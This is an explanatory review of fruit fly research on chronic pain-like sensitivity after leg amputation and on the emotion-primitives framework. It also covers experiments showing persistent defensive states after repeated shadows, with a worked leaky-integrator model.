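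They therefore stimulated the middle leg on the uninjured side. A week after the amputation, the muscle responded about 0.2 milliseconds sooner than in intact flies, and its response lasted about 0.2 milliseconds longer. Neither change appeared in flies whose GABA neurons had p35, so the effect on the uninjured side depended on the death of GABA neurons.

Each of these differences is only a fifth of the one-millisecond interval between the equipment's readings. Averaging many responses can reveal a difference this small, but a single response cannot, and recording at a higher rate would make the result more secure. A response that arrives 0.2 milliseconds sooner also does not explain why a fly jumps at 38 °C at all. To explain that, it would be more useful to measure the weakest stimulus that triggers an escape. Khuong and colleagues mention in their discussion that responses became more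 probable after injury, but the figures in their main results are for speed and duration.

The stimulation method is another limitation. Khuong and colleagues placed electrodes in the femur and gave 10-microsecond pulses of up to 60 volts. These pulses could excite touch and position sensors in the leg as well as nociceptors, so the faster response may not be specific to signals about harm.

Khuong and colleagues assume that acetylcholine from the severed neurons kills GABA neurons on both sides of the nerve cord, which would explain why the opposite leg is affected. They acknowledge that the GABA neurons could instead die from extra activity in the remaining middle leg, which the fly may use more after losing the other. In that case the allodynia would result more from the fly compensating for its missing leg than from the dying nerve.

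The existing experiments fit both explanations. Tetanus toxin silenced the *ppk*-expressing neurons of both legs, so it would have blocked a harmful signal from either. Flies with p35 or with less nAChRα1 kept their GABA neurons, which shows how the neurons die but not which leg's signals kill them. Silencing the sensory neurons of one leg at a time, or preventing the opposite leg from moving, could distinguish between the two explanations. Khuong and colleagues also could not tell whether the faster response came from stronger connections within the usual escape circuit or from a different route to the muscle.

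### Changes in the nerve cord and a response that needs the head

Khuong and colleagues found no loss of GABA staining in the brain, but the escape response to leg stimulation depended on the brain. When they removed a fly's head and stimulated its leg, the flight muscle no longer responded. The last part of the escape pathway, which runs through a pair of large neurons called the giant fibres, can work without the brain, so the muscle had not simply lost its ability to respond. The signal from the leg seems to travel up to the brain and back down to the thorax.

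This is compatible with a change confined to the nerve cord. The cord's inhibitory neurons may normally limit how much of the leg's signal reaches the brain. If the injury weakens this inhibition, even the weak signal from a 38 °C surface could reach the brain and start an escape. Jones and colleagues identified a possible route for signals from the abdomen. One group of neurons that ascend to the brain connects strongly to the giant fibres, and flies jumped when red light activated that group. It is not known whether signals from the leg use the same neurons.

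The brain may also have changed in ways that GABA staining would not detect, such as in the strength of its connections. Whether flies need their heads to respond may depend on the stimulus, since headless flies jumped or tumbled on a 42 °C plate in the diabetic neuropathy experiments. Khuong and colleagues did not report testing headless amputated flies at 38 °C.

### An independent replication and a role for astrocytes

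Prokhorenko and Smyth adapted the amputation method to study astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that surround the connections between neurons and affect how they work. They posted a preprint in June 2023 and published the work in July 2026. They anaesthetised male and female flies with carbon dioxide at five to eight days old and removed the right middle leg. Sham controls were anaesthetised but kept all their legs. The experimenters tested the same flies on the hot plate the day before the injury and one and seven days after it, and scored the videos without knowing each fly's treatment.

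One day after the amputation, injured flies did not jump more at 38 °C than sham controls. By day 7 they jumped significantly more, and reducing TrpA1 in the *ppk*-expressing neurons prevented this increase. Males and females did not differ. GABA staining in the nerve cord had also fallen by day 7. Prokhorenko and Smyth reproduced the delayed allodynia and the loss of GABA using a different strain of fly and a control for the anaesthetic.

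They then looked for activity in the astrocytes. They could not predict when it would occur, so they used a genetic reporter that makes a cell produce green fluorescent protein after its calcium rises. The fluorescence reflects calcium activity over roughly the previous 12 to 24 hours. It stayed low for three days after the amputation, rose sharply on day 4 and fell almost to its original level on day 5. The astrocytes were therefore probably active between days 3 and 4, shortly before the day Khuong and colleagues first saw allodynia. This time course is based on as few as four nerve cords per day.

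The rise occurred throughout the nerve cord, although the middle leg's nerve enters only one part of it. Signals can spread between astrocytes through channels that link them, and reducing a component of these channels partly prevented the allodynia.

The calcium enters astrocytes by a process that depends on two proteins, Stim and Orai. When the calcium store inside a cell runs low, Stim detects this and opens Orai, a channel in the outer membrane that lets in calcium from outside. Prokhorenko and Smyth used RNA interference to reduce each protein in astrocytes only. Either treatment strongly suppressed the calcium signal on day 4. On day 7, the treated injured flies did not jump more at 38 °C than uninjured flies, and the injury had not reduced GABA in their nerve cords. Uninjured flies with the same treatments still jumped often at 42 °C, so reducing Stim or Orai in astrocytes does not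 make flies insensitive to heat.

Astrocytes can also cause allodynia without an injury. Prokhorenko and Smyth gave uninjured flies a mutant form of Orai that is always open, which raised calcium in the astrocytes. These flies jumped at 38 °C about as often as flies seven days after an amputation, while extra copies of normal Orai did not have this effect. Prokhorenko and Smyth did not report whether the flies with the open channel had lost GABA neurons. If the flies had kept these neurons, astrocytes could produce allodynia without killing inhibitory cells.

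In uninjured flies, reducing Orai in astrocytes modestly reduced GABA staining, which complicates the Orai results. In their discussion, Prokhorenko and Smyth also mention slightly higher astrocyte calcium and more jumping at 38 °C in these flies, although in their results section they describe the jumping as no different from that of controls. They suggest that other calcium channels may compensate for the missing Orai, or that its absence during development affects astrocytes. Reducing Stim gave cleaner results, so the conclusion does not rest on Orai alone.

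It is not known how astrocytes fit into the sequence that Khuong and colleagues described. Astrocytes could release something that kills GABA neurons, or they could act earlier and make the neurons more vulnerable to acetylcholine. Prokhorenko and Smyth did not measure Twist or caspase activity, which would have helped show whether the calcium signal comes before or after those steps. Their reporter also cannot show when within a day, or where within an astrocyte, the calcium rises. They tried to film calcium signals in living adult flies but did not succeed.

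### More than a count of jumps

Some injured flies in these experiments rolled over or made seizure-like movements as well as jumping. Some jumped in bursts, while others jumped at intervals throughout the minute. To capture these differences, Prokhorenko and Smyth scored every frame of video as 1 for ordinary behaviour such as walking or grooming, 2 for jumping and 3 for rolling or seizure-like movement. They then trained a statistical classifier to distinguish injured flies from sham controls by how these scores changed over a minute.

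The classifier correctly labelled 80% of its training flies. Among other amputated flies, it labelled most of those with reduced Stim or Orai as uninjured. The table includes flies with reduced IP3 receptor, the protein that releases calcium from the internal store. In the two control groups, RNA interference targeted a gene with no role in the response. The counts come from the supplement to an earlier version of the work and match the published percentages where both exist.

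| Amputated flies | Classified as uninjured |
|---|---|
| Control, interference in astrocytes | 6 of 21 |
| Control, interference in *ppk*-expressing neurons | 8 of 58 |
| Stim reduced in astrocytes | 31 of 38 |
| Orai reduced in astrocytes | 17 of 24 |
| IP3 receptor reduced in astrocytes | 31 of 45 |

The classifier's results therefore agree with the jump counts, but they also show that individual flies vary. Even in the control groups, 14 of the 79 injured flies behaved more like uninjured ones. Allodynia after amputation is a difference between groups, and one fly's behaviour at 38 °C does not reliably show whether an injury has sensitized it.

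### How the two designs compare

| | Khuong and colleagues | Prokhorenko and Smyth |
|---|---|---|
| Age at injury | 7 days | 5 to 8 days |
| Controls | Intact flies | Flies given anaesthetic only |
| Sex | Not stated in the main text | Both, with separate analyses |
| Test days after injury | 1, 2, 5, 7, 14, 21 | 1, 7 |
| Temperatures for injured flies | 25 to 42 °C | 38 °C |
| Unit of analysis for jumps | Group of ten flies | Single fly |
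| Measure of lost inhibition | GABA staining and number of labelled nuclei | Area of GABA staining |

The replication confirms the delay, the response at 38 °C and the loss of GABA at one week. It does not confirm that the allodynia lasts for three weeks, because Prokhorenko and Smyth stopped at day 7 and relied on Khuong and colleagues for what happens afterwards. Prokhorenko and Smyth tested only uninjured flies at 42 °C, so they did not check whether injury leaves the response to that temperature unchanged. They also did not repeat the experiments with p35, nAChRα1 or Twist.

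The two groups also counted their samples differently. One fly's jump may set off another's in the same chamber, so Khuong and colleagues treated each group of ten as a single observation. Prokhorenko and Smyth treated each fly as a separate observation, although a typical condition consisted of four groups of 10 to 12 flies, so their tests may make the differences look more certain than they are. The agreement between the laboratories is better evidence than the small p-values in either paper.

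Neither group measured how the heat-sensitive neurons in the five remaining legs respond after the injury. In larvae, ultraviolet damage lowers the temperature at which class IV neurons start to fire faster. A similar change in the adult's uninjured legs would send a stronger signal to the nerve cord at 38 °C. The p35 experiments show that such a change could not produce the allodynia by itself, because flies that kept their GABA neurons did not become sensitive, but it could add to the effect of the lost inhibition.

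Khuong and colleagues describe the loss of inhibition as irreversible, but both groups counted GABA at day 7 and neither reported a later count. If the neurons are dead and nothing replaces them, their absence would explain why the sensitivity lasts for at least three weeks. But the nervous system might eventually compensate for the loss, or the sensitivity might come to depend on other changes, such as stronger connections in the escape circuit. Every genetic treatment in the two sets of experiments was in place before the amputation, so the results show that the loss of GABA neurons is necessary for allodynia to develop, but not that it is necessary for allodynia to persist. Restoring inhibition two weeks after the injury would test that.

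Both designs used heat as the only harmful stimulus, so they do not show whether an amputated fly also overreacts to pressure, irritant chemicals or signs of a predator. In a chamber 3 mm high with a uniformly heated floor, a fly has no cooler place to go.

### Drugs, ants and other tests

The Sydney laboratory followed up its result with gabapentin, a drug that doctors prescribe for pain after nerve damage. The drug acts on a part of the calcium channels that neurons need to release their signals. In flies, this part is a protein called Straightjacket. Khuong, Hamoudi and colleagues (2019), in *Peripheral straightjacket (α2δ Ca2+ channel subunit) expression is required for neuropathic sensitization*, suggest that drugs of this type prevent hypersensitivity after nerve injury by preserving central inhibition. This would fit the excitotoxic mechanism, since sensory neurons that release less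 acetylcholine should do less harm to the GABA neurons. *Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model* supports the drug's effect with a feeding-based test, in which both gabapentin and a reduction of Straightjacket in the nociceptors weakened the flies' responses. Neither result independently replicates the amputation experiment.

In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) tried the method on 300 black garden ants. They cut off the foot of the left middle leg in 100 ants, burned it with a soldering iron in another 100, and only handled it in the rest. They gave all the ants an anaesthetic. After 20 minutes, 24 hours and 96 hours, they put the ants on a hot plate whose temperature rose in steps to 42 °C. Ants do not jump from heat as flies do, so the researchers measured how fast the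 ants walked and how much of the time they were moving.

At 96 hours, ants with an amputated foot began to speed up at 36 °C and to spend more time moving at 38 °C, compared with 38 °C and 40 °C for handled ants. At 24 hours, the speed of ants with an amputation rose more steeply with temperature than that of handled ants, which Vorjans and colleagues interpret as hyperalgesia, but this difference was gone by 96 hours. Burned ants gave inconsistent results, probably because the burn did too much damage. Only 70 of them were alive at 96 hours, compared with 85 ants with an amputation and 87 handled ants.

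The evidence for allodynia is weaker in ants than in flies. Vorjans and colleagues defined each group's threshold as the first temperature at which its movement rose significantly above its own baseline, so a threshold two degrees lower does not mean the groups differed significantly. For time spent moving, the amputated ants' threshold was the same at 24 and 96 hours, while the handled controls' threshold rose from 38 to 40 °C. The gap between the groups therefore opened because the controls became less responsive. The speed results are more persuasive because the amputated ants' threshold fell. Vorjans and colleagues did not examine the nerve cord, so it is unknown whether ants lose GABA neurons after an injury.

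Few other tests have appeared. Fly studies with *chronic* in the title do not always concern lasting effects of injury. *The parabss1 Drosophila melanogaster as Model for Chronic Nociception*, for example, describes mutant larvae with an altered sodium channel that are more sensitive to an irritant chemical without having been hurt. No failed attempt to reproduce the amputation result seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because few laboratories have tried to reproduce it and failures often go unpublished. The three-week duration, which makes the fly's sensitivity look most like a chronic condition, still rests on one group's experiments.

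## The emotion-primitives framework

Biologists need an account of emotion that does not rely on reported feelings to judge whether an injured fly's lasting sensitivity to heat, or a fly's agitation after a series of shadows, resembles an emotion. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) offered one that fly researchers now use. David Anderson studies neural circuits in flies and mice, and Ralph Adolphs studies emotion in people.

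### Emotion as a cause

Anderson and Adolphs define an emotion as a central state encoded by the activity of particular neural circuits. The state causes behaviour, bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, and changes in how the animal processes information. In people it also causes feelings, which they can report. On this account, these are all effects of the emotion rather than parts of it.

William James argued in 1884 that the feeling of an emotion follows the body's reaction instead of causing it. In the usual paraphrase, which simplifies him, people feel afraid of a bear because they run from it. The sight of the bear sets off the running and the pounding heart, and the feeling of fear is the person's awareness of them. On his view, an animal without such awareness would run with no emotion between the sight and the running.

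Many psychologists count behaviour and feeling as parts of an emotion. In appraisal theories, for example, an animal evaluates a stimulus in a series of checks, and the evaluation, bodily response, behaviour and feeling together make up the emotion. On this view, researchers would have to show that a fly feels something before they could show that it has a complete emotion. If an emotion is instead a cause of behaviour, they can look for it by altering neurons and watching what the fly does.

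Running also changes what an animal sees and how its body works, which can strengthen or weaken the state that made it run. Some researchers conclude that nobody can separate cause from effect here. Anderson and Adolphs answer that psychologists have mostly had to rely on observation, whereas in flies an experimenter can switch neurons on or off and see whether the behaviour changes. Such an experiment could show that a central state causes running, but it would not refute James's theory of where feelings come from, because the running could still produce a feeling.

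### Four properties and the reflex

Anderson and Adolphs list four "emotion primitives", properties that they expect emotion states to share across emotions and species. They suggest using these properties to tell emotional behaviour from reflexes. Some of the four distinguish them much better than others.

Scalability means that the state grows with the strength or number of stimuli. As it grows, behaviour may become more vigorous or change in kind. For example, an octopus that has camouflaged itself against a distant threat squirts ink and jets away when the threat comes close. Reflexes can also be graded. A harder tap on the knee produces a bigger kick, and the larvae that Wang and colleagues poked rolled more often as the pressure rose. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, therefore goes too far when he contrasts fear, which can grow from anxiety to panic,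 with reflexes, which he describes as all or none. A switch from one behaviour to another is better evidence of a scalable state than a graded response, but Anderson and Adolphs found few examples of such switches in flies.

Valence is whether a state is positive or negative, as shown by approach or avoidance. Anderson and Adolphs connect it with Charles Darwin's principle of antithesis, that opposite emotions produce opposite expressions. For example, a male fly raises both wings almost vertically to threaten a rival, but holds one wing out horizontally and vibrates it to court a female. But opposite expressions do not always mean opposite valence. In people, fear widens the eyes and nostrils and disgust narrows them, though both emotions are unpleasant. Valence also does not distinguish emotions from reflexes. Adolphs writes that reflexes already have it and that emotions inherited it from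 them.

Persistence means that the state outlasts its cause. The knee-jerk reflex ends almost at once, whereas heart rate and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat has gone. This is a clearer difference, but damage to a reflex's pathway can also change the reflex for a long time. For example, the death of inhibitory neurons may be enough to explain the amputated fly's lasting sensitivity to heat.

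Scalability and persistence may also come from the same mechanism. Anderson and Adolphs point out that a circuit that adds up its input over time has to hold the running total, so its activity can continue after the input stops. A leaky integrator has both properties for this reason. Finding both in an animal therefore does not necessarily provide two independent pieces of evidence for an emotion-like state.

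Generalization has three strands, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Many causes.* Different stimuli can produce the same state, and learning can add new ones. A mouse that has repeatedly heard a tone before an electric shock will freeze at the tone alone.
- *Many effects.* One state changes several things together. A frightened mammal may flee or freeze, and its heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones also rise. The technical term is pleiotropy.
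- *Carry-over between settings.* A state that began in one situation alters how the animal responds to something else in another. After vigorous shaking, honeybees responded to ambiguous odours as if they expected something bad.

The knee jerk is a reflex that has one kind of trigger and moves only the leg. But having many triggers is weak evidence of an emotion-like state, because one type of sensor can respond to several stimuli. For example, larvae roll in response to heat, pressure and acid, and their class IV neurons detect all three. Carry-over is harder to explain as a reflex, since the animal's behaviour is still altered after the original stimulus is gone.

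### Why the question is not whether flies have fear

Darwin wrote in 1872 that insects express anger, terror, jealousy and love by rubbing body parts together to make sounds. Anderson and Adolphs agree that insects can have primitive emotion states, but do not assume these correspond to human categories such as fear or anger. The evidence for fear in other mammals depends on their similarity to people. Mice freeze when threatened, and both freezing in mice and the experience of fear in people require the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Flies have no amygdala, and it is hard to say which of their movements would correspond to a frightened person's.

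Researchers using the emotion-primitives framework ask whether flies have central states with the general features of emotions. A fly could have such a state even if it matched no human emotion. This question is easier to investigate than whether flies have a particular human emotion, because an experimenter can measure how long a state lasts or how far it spreads without deciding what to call it.

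Anderson and Adolphs recommend looking first for behaviour that has "some or all" of the four properties, and then altering neurons to test whether an internal state controls it. They do not say how many properties are enough. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, interpret the framework as requiring all four before a species counts as having emotion in this broad sense. Because the original wording is looser, a claim that flies have "emotion primitives" may rest on anything from one property to four.

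### The circadian clock as a test

Several unrelated mechanisms could produce behaviour with these four properties. To show that one central state produces it, Anderson and Adolphs take a test from research on the circadian clock, which keeps a fly's behaviour, physiology and metabolism on a daily cycle. In the clock, proteins that control genes form a feedback loop inside cells, and their activity rises and falls about once a day.

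Geneticists identified the molecules of the circadian clock by altering molecules one at a time. Altering a component of the clock's feedback loop changed the length or strength of many daily rhythms together, while altering a process that the clock controls changed only the rhythm of that process. The same reasoning applies to a state of agitation. Changing the neurons that hold the state should shift running, feeding and other affected behaviours together, while changing only the neurons that control feeding should leave running the same.

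A small group of neurons that affects aggression in male flies partly meets this test. Anderson and Adolphs report that activating or inhibiting these neurons changed several distinct aggressive behaviours in parallel and in the same direction. The neurons release tachykinin, which also helps sensitize larval nociceptors. However, all the behaviours were forms of aggression, so the result is weaker evidence of effects on unrelated behaviour.

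Any structure early enough in the pathway will pass the test, a weakness that its use with clocks does not reveal. A blind fly would lose every response to a shadow, but its agitation is not located in its eyes. Adolphs deals with this problem by asking whether the state can occur without the structure. A person can be afraid in a dream, so the retina is not part of fear, and a paralysed person can be afraid, so the motor neurons are not part of it either. A similar experiment in flies would activate the candidate neurons without a shadow and check whether all the responses appear.

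The behaviours must also be independent. A fly that runs more is likely to leave its food sooner, so both changes could occur without a common state. A negative result is also hard to interpret. Anderson and Adolphs accept that evolution may have assembled an emotion state from several circuits that also serve other purposes, in which case altering one circuit would shift only some of the outputs.

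Khuong and colleagues' experiments on amputated flies are not such a test. Protecting the GABA neurons prevented the extra jumping at 38 °C and the faster muscle response, but both are part of the escape response.

The test can show that a central state exists, but not that it is an emotion, since the circadian clock also passes and is not considered one. Whether the state is emotion-like depends on which of the listed properties it has.

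### The longer lists of 2018

In 2018 Adolphs and Anderson expanded the framework in a book, *The Neuroscience of Emotion*. The same year, Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler defended its general approach in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*. They collected properties from clear examples of emotion and looked for a set that would distinguish emotions from other mental states. They call the list preliminary and expect an emotion to have most of the properties, but not always all.

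*Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) uses the original four properties and three more. Adolphs and Andler's list also includes appraisal. Much of this was already in the 2014 paper in another form.

| Added property | Meaning | Place in the 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Global coordination | The state engages the whole animal | Covered by the "many effects" strand of generalization |
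| Automaticity | The state quickly takes control of behaviour, though some regulation is possible | Not listed |
| Social communication | Expressions of the state inform or influence others | Mentioned as a frequent function of emotional expression |
| Appraisal | The animal evaluates the stimulus | Discussed as part of a different theory |

The longer list reflects a more specific idea of what emotions are for. Adolphs and Andler place emotions between reflexes and deliberate behaviour, and call this middle position "semiflexibility". An emotion has a limited range of innate triggers, can acquire more through learning, lasts for a limited time and produces a limited range of responses. A reflex has one kind of input and one kind of output, while deliberate behaviour has no preset limits on either. Because Adolphs and Andler define emotions by their function, they accept that a robot could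 in principle have them.

Apart from the time limit, the added properties are less demanding for flies than they look. Automaticity distinguishes emotions from deliberation but not from reflexes, which are the usual alternative explanation of a fly's behaviour. Adolphs likewise describes priority over other behaviour as something reflexes already have. Requiring social communication could wrongly exclude a state, since an animal that hides alone may have nobody to signal to. The 2018 list describes emotions as lasting from seconds to minutes, so the three-week sensitivity of an amputated fly lasts far too long to qualify.

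### Hunger, sleep and sexual drive

The most obvious objection to the list is that its four properties seem to fit motivational states in general, not just emotions. Hunger is a central state that grows with time since the last meal and persists until the animal eats, and animals work to end it. Anderson and Adolphs note that hunger in flies increases the activity of certain dopamine neurons, which makes the sugar-sensing neurons respond more strongly. Sleepiness and sexual drive also build up, persist and change much of what an animal does.

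The 2014 paper does not exclude hunger, and mentions that some researchers call it a "homeostatic emotion". Adolphs and Andler reply that anyone who defines emotions by how they feel must also explain why hunger and pain are not emotions, since both are pleasant or unpleasant and motivate behaviour. This is a fair point against such definitions, but the list of primitives has the same difficulty.

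Adolphs now explicitly limits emotions to states that concern something in the environment, such as a predator. This excludes hunger, thirst and pain, which concern the body. He also excludes startle and pain because they are too undifferentiated, and moods because they are not brief episodes. He counts mating and play as core positive emotions, but excludes eating. He admits that the boundary is partly a matter of labels.

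This boundary excludes the sensitivity that follows an amputation, even if further experiments showed that it has all four properties. The agitation that follows a shadow could qualify because it begins with something in the environment, but only if it differs from a general startle and from a lasting mood. Persistence is therefore evidence of an emotion only up to a point, and nobody has said exactly where that point is for a fly.

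### Reading valence from behaviour

If "negative" means only that an animal moves away, every withdrawal shows negative valence. Paul and Mendl note that nearly all animals that can move approach some things and withdraw from others. Valence in this sense describes the behaviour and cannot also explain it. Anderson and Adolphs reply that valence need not refer to conscious experience and can serve as a scale for comparing states. This use is consistent, but under it a fly's retreat from a shadow is not evidence that the shadow is unpleasant for the fly.

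Learning is a better measure of a stimulus's value to an animal than the immediate reaction. An experimenter can present a neutral odour or place together with the stimulus and later test whether the animal avoids that odour or place when the stimulus is absent. Anderson and Adolphs describe such experiments, in which male flies came to prefer an odour they had encountered while mating. This preference shows that mating had a positive value that influenced the flies' later choices, beyond any reflex it triggered.

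Another approach is to look for one measure that positive and negative events change in opposite directions. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* does this with flies in an open arena, using one aspect of their movement as a stand-in for valence. The comparison is useful but depends partly on the experimenters' judgment, because they have to decide beforehand which events are positive and which are negative.

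### Everyday ideas and evolved functions

In a comment published with Adolphs and Andler's article, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino calls the listed properties platitudes of everyday psychology. He thinks the ordinary category of emotion is too mixed for one theory, and proposes one for intense, brief states that many species share and another for milder, longer ones that depend on language. Adolphs and Andler reply that everyday psychology is only a starting point, which research will correct. They also see no need for separate theories, since intensity and duration vary continuously. If emotions do form clusters, they argue, experiments should reveal them.

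Scarantino also finds an inconsistency in how Adolphs and Andler use the word "function". They infer emotions from their present causes and effects, yet they claim that an exact physical copy of a person would at first have no emotions, because it would have no history. Scarantino argues that if present effects are enough, the copy has emotions as soon as it exists. Adolphs and Andler respond that both kinds of function, present and historical, are useful, and that only a history allows scientists to tell a working emotion from a malfunction. Fly experiments also combine the two kinds. Researchers can film a fly running when a shadow passes, but calling the running a defence assumes something about the predators of its ancestors.

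### The dispute over the word

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux suggested in 2012 that scientists should drop the word "emotion". In ordinary speech it refers to feelings, which only people can report, so an experiment that measures freezing in a rat can easily appear to show that the rat feels afraid. The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* describes a similar worry that spread in the 2010s, that the word "fear" implied human-like experience in rodents although the experiments tested only simple learning and defensive reactions.

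In an essay about their book, Anderson and Adolphs compare emotion with vision and memory. Neuroscientists study vision and memory in animals without measuring conscious experience, and few people object to their using those words. Researchers who set conscious experience aside can still study behaviour, which anyone can measure and which Anderson and Adolphs consider firmer evidence than people's descriptions of their own feelings.

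Adolphs and Andler discuss a limit of this comparison. A person can detect and use visual information without much concern for what seeing is like, but how an emotion feels seems central to it. They answer that this may weaken the analogy without showing that their method is wrong. That is a reasonable defence of the research, though readers may still take "emotion" in its usual sense. This risk is greater with flies, because there is less independent reason to assume that they feel anything.

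Paul and Mendl distinguish descriptive definitions, which record how people use a word, from prescriptive definitions, which specify what a scientist intends to study. They consider the everyday concept of emotion too centred on human experience to apply clearly to other animals, so research on animals needs prescriptive definitions. Much of the dispute arises when someone states a result using a prescriptive definition and others interpret it using the descriptive one.

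Terms can also change meaning within the framework. In 2014 an "emotion primitive" was a property such as persistence, but in the essay Anderson and Adolphs apply the term to the fly's whole internal state after a shadow. "Emotion-like state" avoids this confusion, though it still suggests a resemblance that each experiment has to establish. Baciadonna and colleagues suggest that "learned thanatosis", meaning learned immobility, might be a better term than "learned helplessness" for the behavior of flies that stop trying to escape after heat or shocks they could not control. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) warns that a change in the chemicals that regulate an insect's neurons is not in itself an emotion.

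### Where to draw the line

Other definitions of emotion would include fewer species. Paul and Mendl compare the four-property framework with two that depend on learning. Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishers. A reward, in his definition, is something an animal will learn an arbitrary action to obtain, so automatic movement towards food does not count. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine connect emotion with goal-directed learning, in which an animal knows what its action will bring.

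In an experiment on goal-directed learning, rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then made one food aversive by pairing it with an injection that causes sickness. When the rats could choose again, they less often performed the action that had produced that food. This showed that they had learned which food each action produced, as well as that the action was rewarded. Goal-directed learning is hard to demonstrate, and in 2018 Paul and Mendl knew of no other animal in which the key experiments on how rats revalue a reward had been successfully repeated. Fruit flies fall within the four-property definition, but it was then unclear whether they met Rolls's definition.

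Adolphs expects evolution to have added the properties piecemeal, so that many species have only some of them. The courtship displays of birds, for example, have valence and persistence but are not very scalable and hardly generalize. He writes that where scientists place the boundary between such states and true emotions may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery". He thinks the rather stereotyped behaviours of insects lack some features of mammalian emotion and are closer to the building blocks from which emotions evolved.

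He also qualifies the evidence from aggression in flies. The few central neurons that control aggression resemble command neurons in many respects. Command neurons are cells that trigger a fixed behaviour, such as a crayfish's escape. But the aggression neurons do not produce an attack by themselves. They recruit other neurons and make the fly more likely to attack when it meets a suitable stimulus, which is closer to what a central state would do.

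Baciadonna and colleagues are more willing to use the framework for insects, but they insist on combining behavioural measures with measurements of physiology and brain activity. Many invertebrates learn to defend themselves against a signal of harm, and these responses alone are not enough to show emotion.

The Transmitter's essay proposes the stricter criterion that an animal should use an internal model of its surroundings to infer a threat. In one test, a rodent learns that two neutral stimuli go together, and then that one of them predicts something unpleasant. If the rodent now treats the other stimulus as a threat, it has inferred the danger, because that stimulus never accompanied anything unpleasant. None of the four properties requires such an inference. A fly could stay agitated for minutes after a shadow, and behave differently towards food as a result, without any model of what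 the shadow meant.

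## Persistence and scalability: how a fly's state builds up and fades

Persistence and scalability are the easiest of the four emotion primitives to measure. An experimenter can vary the number of threats, record how strongly a fly reacts, and time how long the reaction lasts after the last threat. Researchers have done this with shadows and puffs of air, and have run similar tests on the neurons that drive courtship and fighting. Several of the results can be described by a leaky integrator, a model in which each stimulus adds to a state that fades over time. Researchers have found some of the neurons involved in courtship and fighting, but they do not yet seem to have found the ones that keep a fly agitated after a shadow.

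### The shadow experiments

Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) asked in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State* whether a fly's defence against something moving overhead is purely a reflex. They put flies in an enclosed arena that the flies could walk around in but not escape, and swept a paddle across it to cast a shadow like that of a predator flying above. Kaplan and Trout had earlier done a similar test by hand, but the new apparatus let Gibson and colleagues repeat the same shadow and vary the number and spacing of the passes.

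After repeated shadows, the flies walked faster, hopped more and occasionally froze. Speed and hopping rose with the number and frequency of shadows, and stayed high after the shadows stopped. Gibson and colleagues found that responses built up from one shadow to the next only when the interval was short. Some trace of the earlier shadows must therefore have remained in the fly and faded during longer intervals, because if each shadow set off a separate reflex, the tenth should have about the same effect as the first at any spacing.

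Freezing is harder to place on a scale of intensity. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, a 2022 review, reports that flies are more likely to freeze than to flee from an approaching object if they are walking slowly when it appears. If the same is true of shadows, whether a fly freezes depends partly on how fast it was walking, not only on the strength of its state.

Gibson and colleagues also tested hungry flies that had gathered on food. The shadows drove them off, and they took longer to return when they had seen more shadows. No shadow was overhead during this delay, so a reflex to a present stimulus cannot explain why they stayed away despite their hunger.

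Part of the delay could be the time a fly needs to find the food again. More shadows make flies run faster, and a fly that has run farther may take longer to return even if it would eat as soon as it arrived. Experimenters could check this by watching whether flies that cross the food during the delay stop to feed, or by gently moving other flies off the food without a shadow and timing their return.

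Reports of how long the effect lasts range from seconds to minutes. The flies that left the food ran about for several seconds before they returned. Vice quoted Anderson as saying that the state can influence behaviour "for minutes after the threat has passed". Both durations could be right, because different behaviours may return to normal at different times as the state fades.

These results concern only behaviour. In *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, an article from Caltech, where the group worked, Gibson says the experiments can address how emotion states work but not whether flies have feelings.

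### One equation for both properties

Gibson and colleagues modelled these responses by assuming an internal state that behaves as a leaky integrator of the fly's exposure to shadows. The simplest equation for such a state is

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*/τ + *g*·*s*(*t*)

with these symbols:

- *x* is the level of the state at time *t*, and is zero in a calm fly.
- τ (tau) is the time constant, which sets how slowly the state fades. Without further input, about 37% of the state is left after a time τ.
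- *s*(*t*) is the input, a very brief pulse each time a shadow passes and zero the rest of the time.
- *g* is the gain, the amount that one shadow adds to *x*. It has nothing to do with the feedback strength in the octopamine loop of larvae, which also went by the letter *g*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Gibson and colleagues. Suppose each shadow adds 1 to the state *x*, shadows come every second and τ is 10 seconds. The first shadow raises *x* to 1. One second later *x* has fallen to 0.90, and the second shadow raises it to 1.90. If no more shadows come, *x* stays above 1 for about 6 seconds. Ten shadows raise *x* to 6.64, and it stays above 1 for about 19 seconds after the last one.

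In general, if *n* shadows pass at intervals of Δ seconds, the level just after the last one is

*x* = *g*(1 − e^(−*n*Δ/τ)) / (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)),

and *x* then takes τ·ln(*x*/θ) seconds to fall to any lower level θ. With the same gain and time constant, changing the number and spacing of the shadows gives these values:

| Number of shadows | Interval | Highest level of *x* | Time above 1 after the last shadow |
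|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 1.90 | 6 s |
| 5 | 1 s | 4.13 | 14 s |
| 10 | 1 s | 6.64 | 19 s |
| 20 | 1 s | 9.09 | 22 s |
| 10 | 3 s | 3.67 | 13 s |
| 10 | 10 s | 1.58 | 5 s |
| 10 | 30 s | 1.05 | 0.5 s |

If a fly stays off its food while *x* is above 1, the equation reproduces the pattern that Gibson and colleagues observed. More shadows keep the fly away longer, and the effects of shadows that are far apart hardly add up.

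Persistence and scalability both come from the slow leak, because part of each shadow's effect remains when the next shadow arrives. If τ were 0.1 seconds, each shadow's effect would vanish before the next one arrived, and ten shadows would have no more effect than one.

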